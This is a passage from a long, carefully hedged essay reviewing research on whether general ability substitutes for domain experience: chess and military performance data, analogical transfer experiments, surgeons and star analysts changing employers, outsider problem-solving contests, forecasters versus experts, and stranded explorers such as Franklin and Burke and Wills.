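The results most likely differ because the tasks test different kinds of memory. To retell a story, a child needs the main ideas, and a child who knows soccer can reconstruct much of the story from how matches usually go. A list of pictures has no plot, so although knowing soccer helps a child think of likely items, the child still has to remember which ones were on the board. Schneider and Bjorklund suggest that the high-IQ children had greater memory capacity, and that knowledge is less likely to eliminate the effect of IQ when a task calls for a deliberate strategy.

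### Racetrack experts

Ceci and Liker's *A Day at the Races*, the best-known study of adults, compared 14 experts at handicapping (judging each horse's chances) with 16 less skilled regulars at a racetrack. The average IQ was 100.8 among the experts and 99.3 among the others, both almost exactly average for the population. Yet the experts, including some with low IQs, combined many facts about each horse in a complicated way.

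Douglas Detterman and Kathleen Spry reanalysed the data in 1988. Among the experts, those with higher IQs tended to pick the top horse more often, with a correlation of 0.35 on a scale from −1 to 1. Among the non-experts, those with higher IQs tended to pick it less often, with a correlation of −0.25. Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald (2019), in their review *Domain-General Models of Expertise*, take these results as a reason to doubt that IQ is unrelated to success at the track.

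Neither analysis included enough people to settle the matter. The 95% confidence interval around the experts' correlation runs from about −0.2 to 0.7, which is compatible with anything from a slight disadvantage to a very large advantage. The study does show that a person of average or below-average IQ can become very good at a complicated judgement. But Ceci and Liker compared regulars with other regulars, so their results can't show how quickly a brilliant newcomer would catch up.

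### Does ability stop mattering once people have experience?

Chase and Simon's findings suggest how experience might make up for lower general ability. People can hold only a few things in mind at once while working with them, a limit psychologists call working memory capacity. Chess masters get around this limit by treating whole groups of pieces as single items. According to the circumvention-of-limits hypothesis, practice has this effect in other fields too, so general ability matters for beginners but matters less as people become skilled.

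A simple way to write the question down is

$$\text{performance} = a + b\,g + c\,k + d\,(g \times k)$$

where $g$ is general ability, $k$ is knowledge or practice in the domain, and $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are numbers that researchers estimate from data. Both $g$ and $k$ count from the average. If $d$ is negative, each extra unit of ability is worth less to people who know more, as the hypothesis predicts. If $d$ is zero, ability is worth the same at every level of knowledge. For the children with the soccer pictures, $d$ was close to zero: in grade 4, the high-IQ children recalled 13 percentage points more than the low-IQ children among the experts and 11 points more among the novices.

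The largest body of evidence for the hypothesis comes from chess. Alexander Burgoyne and colleagues combined 19 studies in 2016 and found an average correlation of 0.22 between cognitive ability and chess skill, so a player one standard deviation above average in ability (an IQ of about 115) would on average be 0.22 standard deviations above average in chess. For fluid intelligence, the correlation was 0.33 among unranked players and 0.10 among ranked ones.

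Hambrick and colleagues, two of whom worked on the chess analysis, warn against reading this result as circumvention, although it looks like it. Nearly all the ranked players were adults, while nearly all the unranked ones were children or teenagers. The studies also measured skill by tournament rating in one group and by a chess test in the other. Either difference could have changed the correlation.

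Selection could also have weakened the correlation. Players who find chess hard tend to give up, so those with low general ability who reach a ranking probably have some other advantage, such as unusual dedication. Similarly, height helps people get into professional basketball, and shorter players get in only if they are exceptionally good at other things. A weak correlation among experts is therefore poor evidence that ability didn't help them become experts.

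Two smaller studies measured both ability and experience directly. In the first, 67 people with varying amounts of geological knowledge mapped an area's bedrock from the rocks visible at the surface. Good spatial ability led to more accurate maps, but only among those who knew less geology, as the hypothesis predicts. In the second, 57 pianists played music they hadn't seen before. The amount they had practised explained 45% of the differences in how well they played, and working memory capacity explained another 7.4%. Working memory helped the most practised pianists about as much as the least practised.

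The tasks might explain the difference. A geologist who recognises a formation can take time over it, while a sight-reader has to keep up with unfamiliar music. Still, 57 pianists are too few to detect a modest interaction, so the study doesn't refute the hypothesis.

Hambrick and colleagues list 15 studies that bear on this, including the chess analysis. Three support circumvention, ten don't, and two are mixed or unclear. I wouldn't put much weight on that count. In one of the ten, spatial ability correlated 0.39 with skill at a simulated operation among less experienced surgeons and 0.02 among more experienced ones. It counts as a "no" because the difference narrowly missed statistical significance, with 48 people in one group and 45 in the other. Hambrick and colleagues also conclude that not much can be made of these results.

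In 2001, Hiromi Masunaga and John Horn tested 263 players of the board game Go, from beginners to professionals. Fluid intelligence correlated 0.27 on average with choosing good moves in positions that the researchers supplied. The correlation didn't vary significantly between groups. Within each group, though, fluid intelligence had no significant correlation with a player's rank. Hambrick and colleagues suggest that a skilled player in a real game can steer towards familiar positions, which the test didn't allow. If so, experienced people need less general ability partly because they can steer towards situations they know, which newcomers can't do.

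### Soldiers with more ability or more service

Studies of job performance are much larger, and they measure what people do instead of what they comprehend. In 1988 Frank Schmidt, John Hunter, Alice Outerbridge and Stephen Goff published results for 1,474 American soldiers who worked as tank repairmen, tank crew, supply specialists or cooks. The soldiers had taken the Armed Forces Qualification Test, which covers arithmetic, mathematics, vocabulary and reading. They also performed samples of their work under observation. Over the first five years of experience, the correlation between test scores and work performance stayed between 0.38 and 0.42, and the more able soldiers kept about the same lead they had started with.

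Beyond five years the groups seemed to converge on most measures, which might be a late sign of circumvention. But only one of the 12 tests for a change in the effect of ability was significant, and it had no clear interpretation.

A larger military project compares able newcomers with less able veterans more directly. In 1991, Alexandra Wigdor and Bert Green reported on hands-on tests of 7,093 people in 23 military jobs, whom they divided into four bands of ability. The lowest band covered the 10th to 30th percentiles, and the highest covered the 65th and up. On average, people in the lowest band with more than three years in the job did worse than people in the highest band in their first year.

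Hambrick and colleagues later obtained the project's records, which cover 10,088 people in 31 jobs, and fitted an equation like the one above. It puts a number on the rate of exchange between ability and experience. Each percentile of ability was worth about 0.096 points on the hands-on test, and each tenfold increase in months of service about 8.1 points. A soldier at the 75th percentile therefore had an advantage of about 4.8 points over one at the 25th. To make up 4.8 points through service, the less able soldier would need about

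$$10^{4.8/8.1} \approx 3.9$$

times as many months. In other words, an able soldier with one year in the job did about as well as a much less able one with nearly four.

That's a substantial saving, but these newcomers had already completed military training for their jobs, so they were well past their first encounter with the equipment. The trade-off between ability and service is also an average over people who varied a great deal. Ability accounted for only about 4% of the differences in scores and length of service for about 3%, so the equation is poor at predicting how any two particular soldiers will compare. And because equal gains in score require multiplying the length of service, the number of months saved grows with time. A less able soldier would need almost twelve years' service to match an able one with three, far beyond what most of the data cover.

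The correlation between ability and hands-on performance was 0.34 during the first year, then fell to about 0.2 and stayed there. This fits *Is the Relationship Between Cognitive Ability and Job Performance Stable Over Time?*, which argues that ability is critical when workers are learning new tasks or doing unfamiliar ones, and matters less once the work is routine. On that view, ability would remain important even for experienced workers if their job kept changing.

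In the newest analysis, *The Validity of General Cognitive Ability Predicting Job-Specific Performance Is Stable*, Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald (2024) estimated the interaction between ability and time in service across the 31 jobs. It was close to zero, so overall, ability predicted performance about as well among experienced soldiers as among newer ones. The analysis uses the same project's records as their earlier result, so it isn't independent confirmation of that result. Three-quarters of the soldiers had served between one and three years, so the data are much more informative about that period than about a whole career. For longer service, the best evidence is Michael McDaniel's 1986 analysis of some 16,000 American civilian workers. Among those with more than ten years in the job, ability still correlated 0.20 with supervisors' ratings, somewhat less than among newer workers.

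### How strongly does ability predict job performance?

For decades, personnel psychologists quoted a correlation of 0.51 between general ability and job performance, from a 1998 summary by Schmidt and Hunter. In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) concluded that this and many similar figures were too high, and revised the estimate for ability tests to 0.31.

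The error was in a statistical correction. Researchers can measure job performance only among people who got the job. If an employer hires the top half of applicants on an ability test, scores vary about 40% less among the staff than among the applicants, and the correlation with performance shrinks. Researchers therefore adjust it upwards to estimate what it would be among all applicants. But the follow-up paper, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), explains that about 80% of the studies tested people who already had the job. Employers had usually chosen them in other ways, such as by interview, so their ability varied nearly as much as the applicants' did. Earlier analysts had still applied the large correction to these studies.

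*A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) reports an even lower correlation of 0.22, based on 153 samples from this century with 40,740 people in total.

Cucina and Hayes, in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, object that these low figures come from supervisors' ratings, which also reflect office politics and how much of the work a supervisor sees. They calculate from older data collected by Hunter that ability correlates at 0.49 with hands-on tests but only 0.27 with ratings. Sackett and colleagues say hands-on tests measure what people can do at their best, which may differ from what they do day to day.

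The hands-on tests seem more relevant to whether a newcomer can do the work at all, and they favour ability more than the ratings do. An employer may care more about the ratings, but these probably also reflect a person's standing with colleagues, which an able newcomer hasn't had time to earn.

The revised estimates also help explain why knowledge beat ability so clearly in the soccer stories but not among the soldiers. The soccer researchers grouped children by knowledge, whereas the military researchers grouped soldiers by length of service. In Sackett and colleagues' table, job knowledge tests correlate 0.40 with performance, more than ability tests do, while years of experience correlate only 0.07. People can serve for years without learning much, and most of the gain from service comes early, so extra years predict performance poorly in a workforce where nearly everyone is past the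 first year.

Knowledge also depends partly on ability. Cucina and Hayes put the correlation between ability and job knowledge at about 0.50. The soccer experiments are unusual because the high- and low-aptitude experts knew about the same amount, with each group answering roughly ten of the 13 questions correctly. In most jobs, if two people have the same length of service, the less able one will probably also know less about the work.

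## How much of a person's skill carries over to a new setting?

Skill carries over well to settings that closely resemble the old one and poorly to most others. Even surgeons and stock analysts tend to do somewhat worse in an organisation they don't know well. Outsiders do much better when someone gives them a clearly stated problem and can check the answer. Under those conditions they sometimes solve problems that specialists couldn't.

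### The fortress and the tumour

Psychologists call transfer "near" if the two settings are alike and "far" if they aren't. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) illustrates near transfer with someone who can use a Samsung phone and picks up an iPhone. Getting better at mathematics by learning Latin would be far transfer.

In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had people practise judging the areas of paper rectangles, then tested them on other shapes and sizes. Only part of the improvement carried over. They concluded that practice at one task helps with another to the extent that the two share "identical elements". But two problems can share a structure and still look completely different, and then experience with one helps with the other only if the person notices the shared structure.

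*Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980) studied this with a problem about a doctor whose patient has a stomach tumour. A ray strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path, while a weak ray would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Only 8% of students found it without help.

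Other students first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. The roads are mined so that small groups can pass safely but a large force can't. The general sends small groups down different roads, and they all arrive at once. When Gick and Holyoak told these students that the story might help, 76% found at least part of the solution to the tumour problem.

In a later experiment, students memorised the general's story along with two irrelevant ones, took a short break and then got the tumour problem. Of the 12 students who heard that one of the stories might help, 11 solved it. Of the 15 who got no hint, three solved it, but two of those gave only partial solutions and said they hadn't thought of using the stories. The two groups remembered the general's story about equally well. So most of the students without a hint knew the story they needed but didn't see that it applied.

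Suppose a student has to notice the resemblance and then apply the story:

$$P(\text{solve}) = P(\text{notice}) \times P(\text{apply} \mid \text{notice})$$

The hint removes the need to notice that the story is relevant, so the second term, the chance of solving the problem after noticing, is about 0.92. Without a hint, 20% solved the problem, so at most about 22% noticed. When students had only the general's story to remember, 43% succeeded before the hint and 76% after it, so at most about 57% noticed. These are rough figures from small groups, and the difference between the two experiments could be due to chance. The hint effect seems solid, as Bauernschmidt repeated the experiment in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and found it again.

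Nearly all of these students could work through the analogy once they knew to look for one, so reasoning ability wasn't what held them back. A more able person might notice the analogy unprompted more often, but Gick and Holyoak didn't measure ability.

Experts also have difficulty carrying their skill over to a new setting. In *A day at the stock market*, Ceci, Rosenblum and de Bruyn gave racetrack experts a stock-market task with the same form as judging horses. The experts' skill didn't carry over until someone showed them the similarity.

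Some circumstances seem to make it easier to notice a useful connection. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) describe how someone who has seen several examples may form a general rule, which is easier to apply to a new case than any one of the examples. Christensen and Schunn (2005) found that people who had got stuck on a problem used a helpful cue when they came across it later, without any prompting. But in a similar, earlier experiment by Gick and Holyoak, students who worked on the tumour problem before reading the story were no more likely to use the story than students who read it first.

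People also transfer solutions that don't fit the new problem. Gick and Holyoak asked one group of students to plan a general's attack on a fortress, then work out how to treat a tumour with rays. Many suggested sending small groups of soldiers down a single road one after another. Of these students, 42% then proposed spreading the ray treatment out over time, compared with 14% of the others. That doesn't work, because the healthy tissue gets the same dose as the tumour. Even a good analogy can narrow people's thinking. Among students given no story, 28% suggested shielding the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive, compared with only 2% of those who had read the fortress story.

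### Training the mind in general

Even if skills rarely transfer directly, demanding practice might raise general ability, which would help in every setting. People have claimed this for chess, music lessons and working memory exercises. Sala and Gobet combined experiments on children and found small to moderate overall benefits: 0.34 standard deviations for chess, 0.16 for music and 0.12 for working memory training.

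The benefits mostly disappeared in better experiments, where the comparison group also did a new activity. Children who took music lessons gained 0.25 standard deviations compared with children who did nothing, but 0.03 compared with children who did another new activity. For working memory training, the figures were 0.18 and 0.05. This suggests that much of the apparent gain came from the children's expectations or the excitement of doing something new. Only one chess study had given the comparison group another activity, and it found very little benefit.

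*Working memory training in typically developing children* (Sala and Gobet) pooled results from 2,375 children and found that training improved performance on other memory tasks by about 0.45 standard deviations. The gains were larger when the test was more like the training, much as Thorndike and Woodworth would have expected. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) combined the existing meta-analyses, including some on video games. After correcting for placebo effects and journals' tendency to publish positive results, it found that the average effect on tasks unlike the training was zero.

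Researchers still dispute whether music training improves other skills. *Near and far transfer*, a reply to a later analysis by Sala and Gobet, reanalyses their data and reports a significant benefit. Its objection is that they had excluded near-transfer results from the music groups but not from the comparison groups.

Able people may still do well in new fields. Chess players score about half a standard deviation above other people on cognitive tests, probably because able people are more likely to take up chess and stick with it. Sala and colleagues also use general ability to explain why some people excel in several fields, since it helps them learn each one faster. On this account, people keep their general ability when they enter a new field, but they still have to learn the field, and little of their skill from the last one carries over.

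### Surgeons who work at two hospitals

For an expert, a similar job elsewhere is much closer to the old one than mathematics is to chess. It's hard to measure how much skill the expert loses in the move, because people who change jobs also get older and more practised. Researchers can avoid this problem by studying heart surgeons in Pennsylvania, many of whom operate at several hospitals during the same few months.

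Huckman and Pisano's *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance* (2003), an early version of *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* (2006), used records of every coronary bypass patient in one state in 1994 and 1995. The records covered more than 38,000 operations by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals. In an average quarter, about 30% of the surgeons worked at more than one hospital.

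Allowing for how ill they were beforehand, patients were less likely to die in a hospital where their surgeon had operated more in the previous quarter. An increase of one standard deviation in the surgeon's operations there went with a fall of 0.34 percentage points in the risk of death, which was 1.8% for a typical patient. A similar increase in the surgeon's operations at other hospitals went with a fall of 0.01 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

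Familiarity is one explanation. The nurses, anaesthetists and technicians usually work for a single hospital, and a team that has operated together many times needs to talk very little. Another is influence, because a surgeon who brings in a lot of a hospital's bypass patients may be able to demand its best anaesthetists. Huckman and Pisano tried to separate the two by adding each surgeon's share of the hospital's bypass operations to their analysis. Surgeons with larger shares seemed to do better, but the evidence was weak. Adding share also meant that the difference between operations at the same hospital and operations elsewhere was no longer statistically significant. Familiarity therefore looks likely but unproven.

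Causation could also run the other way. A surgeon who gets on well with one hospital's staff from the first day might choose to take more patients there. Using the previous quarter's operations reduces this problem but doesn't rule out a good match that lasts for years. Huckman and Pisano acknowledge that they can't tell from their data whether people suit each other or have learned to work together.

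The losses are modest on average. For a surgeon who does 60% of their operations at one hospital and 40% at another, Huckman and Pisano estimate that doing them all at the first would lower a death rate of 3.00% to 2.68%. If every surgeon in the state did this, about 12 fewer patients would die each year, out of 598. On these figures, most of what makes an operation safe either comes with the surgeon or is already at the hospital, though losing the small part that doesn't carry over can still lead to deaths.

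### Star analysts who change firms

Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008), in *Can They Take It With Them?*, found that star security analysts, who advise investors on which shares to buy, got worse immediately after switching employers and stayed worse for at least five years. This is surprising because their knowledge is mostly in their heads, so it ought to be easy to take to another bank.

Groysberg and Nanda's earlier version uses data on analysts at investment banks from 1988 to 1996. In a 2004 article for managers, Groysberg, Nanda and Nitin Nohria put the number of stars at 1,052 and the average fall in performance at about 20%.

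Performance fell most among analysts who moved alone or to weaker firms. Those who moved between equally good firms did worse for only two years, and those who joined a better firm or brought colleagues had no significant decline.

These differences help separate the loss caused by unfamiliarity from the loss caused by weaker support. Someone who only has to learn how a new firm works should recover, as analysts who moved between equal firms did. But an analyst who joins a weaker firm may have worse support for as long as they stay, however much local experience they gain. Much of the five-year decline may therefore have had little to do with unfamiliarity.

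Luck is another possible explanation. Banks like to hire analysts who have just had an outstanding year, and outstanding years usually involve some luck, so their performance would tend to decline even if they hadn't moved. But luck can't easily explain the whole pattern, because analysts who moved with their teams should then have declined too.

Selection is harder to rule out. The best banks can choose the analysts with the best prospects, while someone whose work is already slipping may have to settle for a weaker bank. The measure of stardom came from a yearly magazine poll of professional investors, so it partly reflects an analyst's standing with clients as well as the quality of their work.

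Skills in other jobs may carry over better. MIT Sloan Management Review's *When 'Stars' Migrate, Do They Still Perform Like Stars?* suggests that hair stylists, massage therapists and chefs can take their expertise and their customers with them.

### Outsiders in problem contests

The newcomers discussed so far have been at a disadvantage, but newcomers seem to have an advantage on InnoCentive, a website where companies post scientific problems with a cash prize, typically about $25,000. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009), in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, found that outsiders solved 49 of 166 problems from the laboratories of 26 firms, most of which had already tried and failed to solve the problems themselves.

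Jeppesen and Lakhani asked people who had submitted solutions to rate how far the problem was from their expertise, from 1 (inside their field) to 7 (outside it). Those who rated it further away were more likely to win. In one case, a company's toxicologists and outside specialists couldn't explain an abnormality they had seen in their research. A protein crystallographer solved it with methods common in her field.

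The effect of distance was small, about 3.3% per step on the scale, and the estimate comes from 320 survey responses, only 39 of them from winners. When Jeppesen and Lakhani left out people who had worked in teams, the effect was not quite statistically significant, even by a lenient standard.

The larger limitation is that people chose which problems to attempt. An average of 241 people read the details of each problem, and only about ten submitted a solution. A crystallographer with nothing to contribute to a toxicology problem would not have submitted one. The study therefore can't show that a randomly chosen outsider would do better than a specialist, and Jeppesen and Lakhani warn against reading it that way. Only about 6% of the people who submitted solutions ever won. Specialists had also already tried these problems, so the remaining ones were those that the usual methods couldn't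 solve.

The winners also relied on existing knowledge, not just intelligence. About 65% of the solvers had doctorates, and 72.5% of the winners said they had based their solution partly or wholly on one that they or somebody else had already developed. Solvers with fewer scientific interests may have been slightly more likely to win, which suggests that specialists from other fields did better than generalists.

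The contests seem to get around the problem that Gick and Holyoak's students had. A company's chemist may never think of a method from crystallography, just as most of the students never thought of the fortress story. But if thousands of scientists see the problem, one of them may find it familiar and can then solve it by near transfer, where the company would have needed far transfer.

### Forecasters against experts

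Forecasting is a better test of general ability, because generalist forecasters answer questions on many subjects in which they have no special training. In the early 2010s, an American intelligence research agency ran a tournament in which volunteers predicted political and economic events. One team, the Good Judgment Project, called the most accurate 2% of its volunteers "superforecasters". A newspaper column later reported that the best amateurs had beaten intelligence analysts with access to secret information by 30%.

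*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), by Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, examines this claim, which came from an unpublished study. The study compared a prediction market among analysts with the best of about twenty methods for combining the volunteers' forecasts. In the market, analysts bet on outcomes and the prices served as forecasts. The best method gave more weight to volunteers with good records and then made the combined forecast more extreme. The study's researchers picked it after seeing the results, although several other methods did almost as well.

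A simple average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts. In IFP's follow-up article, *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), Leech and Yagudin put the volunteers' advantage in a fair comparison at about 10%, which wasn't statistically significant. Most of the well-known 30% advantage therefore came from better methods of combining the forecasts.

The volunteers' forecasts in the study came from thousands of ordinary participants as well as superforecasters, so it didn't test superforecasters on their own. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, has since said that it has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst. The analysts also weren't necessarily experts on the questions. As one reader of the review pointed out, a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been predicting the price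 of the rouble.

Later comparisons have found experienced forecasters and subject experts to be close in accuracy. On 217 questions about infectious disease, experienced forecasters were 3% more accurate than the average expert, and experts with forecasting experience did best. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on a 2022 tournament with 169 superforecasters and domain experts. On the 38 questions with known answers, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering in their own fields, and both did far better than educated members of the public.

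This is a good result for the generalists, but the questions may have been a poor test of expertise. Individuals in both groups failed to beat a rule that predicted no change. Superforecasters also have a lot of practice at forecasting, and much of what they practice, such as checking how often similar events have happened before, probably applies to almost any question. In Thorndike and Woodworth's terms, questions on different subjects still share many elements. Forecasters can also read what the experts have published.

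Experts did better than superforecasters where things were changing quickly. Both groups badly misjudged four measures of AI progress, including a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but experts had given the outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for superforecasters.

Private information can matter even more. American intelligence analysts called the risk of a Russian invasion of Ukraine "notable" in early December 2021 and later "very high". Users of the public forecasting site Metaculus didn't put it above 50% until mid-February, days before the invasion. They may have reasoned well, but they lacked the analysts' private information.

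### What outsiders need from insiders

The surgeons and analysts did worse after moving, while the contest winners and forecasters did well as outsiders, partly because they started from a question someone else had written. A company's scientists first had to work out which part of their project was stuck, separate it from the rest and specify what would count as a solution. That takes local experience, so those scientists deserve some of the credit for an outsider's success.

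The search for a way to find longitude at sea is an early example. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a method accurate to half a degree, with smaller prizes for less accurate ones. John Harrison, a carpenter and clockmaker, solved the problem by building a clock that kept time at sea. Isaac Newton, who advised the judges, had expected the answer to come from astronomy. Harrison was an outsider to astronomy but an expert on clocks, and he didn't need to know how to run a navy because Parliament had turned the navy's problem into a measurable target for accuracy.

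It also matters whether answers can be checked, particularly before anyone relies on them. A company that asks outsiders for solutions can reject nine bad ones and pay for the tenth, losing only the time it spent reading the failures. A hospital can easily count deaths after operations, but by then it's too late to choose a different surgeon. Forecasts fall in between, because nobody can check one until the event, but a long record of past forecasts shows whom to trust.

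Because companies can check the entries in a contest, only the best one counts, whereas Huckman and Pisano counted every operation. If companies had to use a randomly chosen entrant's solution, outsiders would look much worse.

Finally, most of the contest entrants worked alone and didn't consult anyone, whereas a surgeon depends on a team, and an analyst on colleagues and the firm's resources. Naur's group B depended on group A in a similar way.

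It's hard to tell which of these conditions matters most, because they tend to occur together. A problem that someone can state fully is usually also one that an outsider can solve alone and a judge can check. The comparison of analysts comes closest to isolating one condition, whether colleagues came along, because all the analysts kept the same kind of job. Those who brought colleagues had no significant decline, while those who went alone were among the worst affected. But analysts who could persuade a whole team to follow them may already have been better.

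## What happened to capable outsiders in lands they did not know?

Capable outsiders often died in places where local people lived well, and most of those who did well had local people feeding, guiding or teaching them. Unlike the scientists who entered InnoCentive's contests, a stranded explorer had nobody to state the problem, and might only discover a wrong answer by falling ill. The evidence is a set of stories that writers chose because they were striking. Without a full list of expeditions, nobody can calculate how often outsiders failed.

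### Franklin and the Netsilik

In *The cultural niche* (2011), Boyd, Richerson and Henrich argue that nobody is clever enough to work out alone how to live in even one natural habitat. People manage because they learn from others, and the know-how improves over generations. Henrich makes the same case at length in his 2015 book, *The Secret of Our Success*. Part of the evidence is what Boyd and colleagues call the "lost European explorer experiment", in which explorers get stranded where a local population is thriving.

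Sir John Franklin, an experienced Arctic traveller, left England in 1845 to look for the Northwest Passage with two ships and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island, in what is now Arctic Canada. The Netsilik, an Inuit people, had lived there for centuries, but Franklin's men ran short of food and tried to escape on foot. All of them died, mainly of starvation and scurvy.

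Seal hunting shows how much there was to know. In winter, seals keep breathing holes open in the sea ice. The Inuit looked for holes under snow, because a seal can hear footsteps on bare ice. A hunter opened the crust, smelled the hole to check that a seal still used it, and felt the shape of the chamber below with a curved piece of antler. He covered most of the hole again, tethered a bit of down over the gap and stood still in the dark, sometimes for hours. When the down moved, he struck with a harpoon whose head came off in the seal but stayed tied to a line.

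Someone who got one of these steps wrong would usually see no seal, which gives little hint about which step to change. As with the unworn bicycle lock, trial and error would be very slow, and a hungry person can't make many attempts.

The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen wintered on the same island from 1903. He sought out the Netsilik, learned from them how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and drive dog sleds, and later completed the first voyage through the Passage. But Amundsen had a crew of six, while more than a hundred of Franklin's men were still alive when they abandoned ship. Even expert hunters might have struggled to feed that many people in one place, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much knowledge alone would have helped.

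### Burke and Wills at Cooper Creek

The Burke and Wills expedition is more informative because one of the men kept a diary while he starved. It left Melbourne in August 1860 to cross Australia from south to north. Its leader, Robert O'Hara Burke, was a police superintendent. He had no experience of exploration, according to the National Museum of Australia's *Burke and Wills*. William John Wills was the surveyor.

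Aboriginal guides led Burke's advance party for much of the way to Cooper Creek, in the dry interior. Phoenix, who walked the whole route, notes in the doctoral thesis *More like a picnic party* (2017) that the party camped by water most nights, although Wills complained that the guides zigzagged. After the last guide turned back, the party struggled to find water and spent the next two nights without any.

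Burke, Wills, John King and Charles Gray then headed for the north coast with camels carrying 450 litres of water, so they did not have to look for water every night. They got within reach of the sea in February 1861 and turned back at the mangrove swamps. The whole trip from Cooper Creek covered about 3,500 kilometres in 127 days. The outsiders did well at this part because it depended mostly on what they had brought: camels, supplies and Wills's skill at navigation.

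Gray died on the way back. The other three reached their depot at Cooper Creek on 21 April, about nine hours after the men stationed there had given up waiting and left. They dug up the food left for them and set off for a cattle station near Mount Hopeless, about 240 kilometres away. The channels they followed ran out in sand and dry earth. One of their two remaining camels got bogged at the creek and died, and the other grew too weak to stand.

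By early May, Burke, Wills and King were relying partly on gifts from the Yandruwandha, the local people. Wills records in *Journal of a trip from Cooper's Creek towards Adelaide* that on 7 May he ate their fish and nardoo bread until he could eat no more. Three days later he went out to find nardoo and couldn't find "a single tree of it". Nardoo is a small fern that grows on flooded ground, and the part people eat is the hard spore case, which remains after the plant dies. Burke and King went to ask the Yandruwandha about it, but they had moved camp. King happened to notice a flat covered with spore cases on 17 May, a week after Wills's search, which the Yandruwandha could have spared them if they had shared a language and been able to talk.

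They had already tried to ask, but King later said they couldn't make the Yandruwandha understand that they wanted to find the nardoo plant themselves. Phoenix adds that gathering and grinding nardoo was women's work, so the Yandruwandha would have given male guests the finished food.

At the end of May, while Wills was away, a Yandruwandha man took an oilcloth, one of two waterproof sheets the explorers slept under. Burke chased him and fired over his head. That evening the Yandruwandha came back with more fish. Burke knocked the nets out of their hands and told King to shoot, and King fired. King explained afterwards that Burke was afraid the Yandruwandha would always be at the camp if he was too friendly.

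Wills got on with them much better. In early June he stayed with them for a few days to see whether he could live among them, but then they signalled that they were going up the creek and he should go down. When the three explorers followed on 7 June, the camp was empty. The explorers ate little but nardoo for most of the rest of the month, and Burke and Wills died around the beginning of July.

King was 23 and had been in Australia for a year. He went looking for the Yandruwandha and found them. After four days they told him to leave, but he pretended not to understand. He treated a woman's infected arm, and she then kept him supplied with fish and nardoo. He was still alive when a rescue party arrived in September. King may also have been the strongest of the three, since Wills noted in June that he was holding out best.

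The expedition also failed for reasons unrelated to local knowledge. The man in charge of bringing up supplies set out three months late. The depot party's leader came back to Cooper Creek on 8 May, but the explorers had hidden all signs of their visit, so he left again. If the depot party had waited one more day, all three explorers would probably have lived, even without learning more about the creek.

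### Did the nardoo poison them?

In the usual account, Burke and Wills fell ill because of how they prepared nardoo. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and a lack of that vitamin causes beriberi, a disease that weakens the limbs and heart. According to the National Museum of Australia, the Yandruwandha prepared nardoo in a way that eliminated the enzyme, while Burke and Wills ate it raw and so developed beriberi.

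Phoenix shows that this combines two theories that contradict each other. Bergin argued in a 1982 thesis that the Yandruwandha made nardoo safe by baking it, while the explorers ate it as raw paste. In 1994 the biochemists John Earl and Barry McCleary argued that the enzyme resists heat, and that the Yandruwandha made nardoo safe by mixing it with plenty of water. In their view, the explorers' mistake was cooking it with too little water.

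The Yandruwandha ate nardoo both baked and raw. When Wills was their guest on 3 June, they served him nardoo cake and then a bowl of raw flour mixed to a thin paste. The leader of the rescue party saw them bake the flour, and Benny Kerwin, the last speaker of their language, described eating it with water from a mussel shell. Phoenix accepts that the explorers lacked vitamin B1 and that nardoo may have made this worse, but finds too little evidence that the deficiency killed them. Wills's clear-headed final journal entries also count against severe beriberi.

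They were certainly short of food. Each man ate about 600 to 750 grams of nardoo a day. A chemist who analysed a sample in 1985 measured 128 kilocalories per 100 grams, so each man got at most about 960 kilocalories a day. The chemist estimated that each man needed 2.2 kilograms of nardoo a day. Even if they had prepared it perfectly, they would have had only about a third of the energy they needed.

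Besides knowing how to prepare nardoo, the Yandruwandha had fishing nets, other foods, many people to gather and grind, and a habit of moving camp every few days. The explorers lacked much of this, and Wills would have needed most of it even if he had learned to prepare nardoo exactly as the Yandruwandha did.

### Reasoning on the fly

In *The cognitive niche* (2010), Pinker gives individual reasoning a larger role. Animals and plants evolve their defences over many generations, while people can invent a trap or a way to remove a poison within a lifetime. They do this by reasoning about cause and effect, testing the result and improving it.

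One of his examples is an armadillo hunt by the Yanomamö of the Amazon. The hunters had filled a burrow with smoke and dug several holes without finding the animal. One of them knotted the end of a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it, while the others put their ears to the ground to hear where the knot was knocking. They dug there and found the armadillo on the first try.

That is impressive reasoning, but the man already knew a great deal about armadillos. The hunters had recognised an occupied burrow by a particular cloud of insects and had burned crusts from old termite nests because they smoke heavily. Pinker says that some of the method came from earlier generations and some was improvised. Language and cooperation are also central to his theory, and he says that the Inuit depended on parkas, kayaks and harpoons to settle the far north. He isn't claiming that a clever person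 could arrive there alone and cope.

The two sides disagree mainly about how the know-how arose. Pinker thinks people work out why something is useful and pass that understanding on. Boyd and colleagues think people often copy what successful neighbours do without knowing why it works. For example, a hunter might copy the thickness, taper and sinew plaiting of his uncle's bow when only the plaiting makes it shoot further. If many local practices developed this way, a newcomer can't always learn the reasons by asking, and may drop an important step because it looks pointless.

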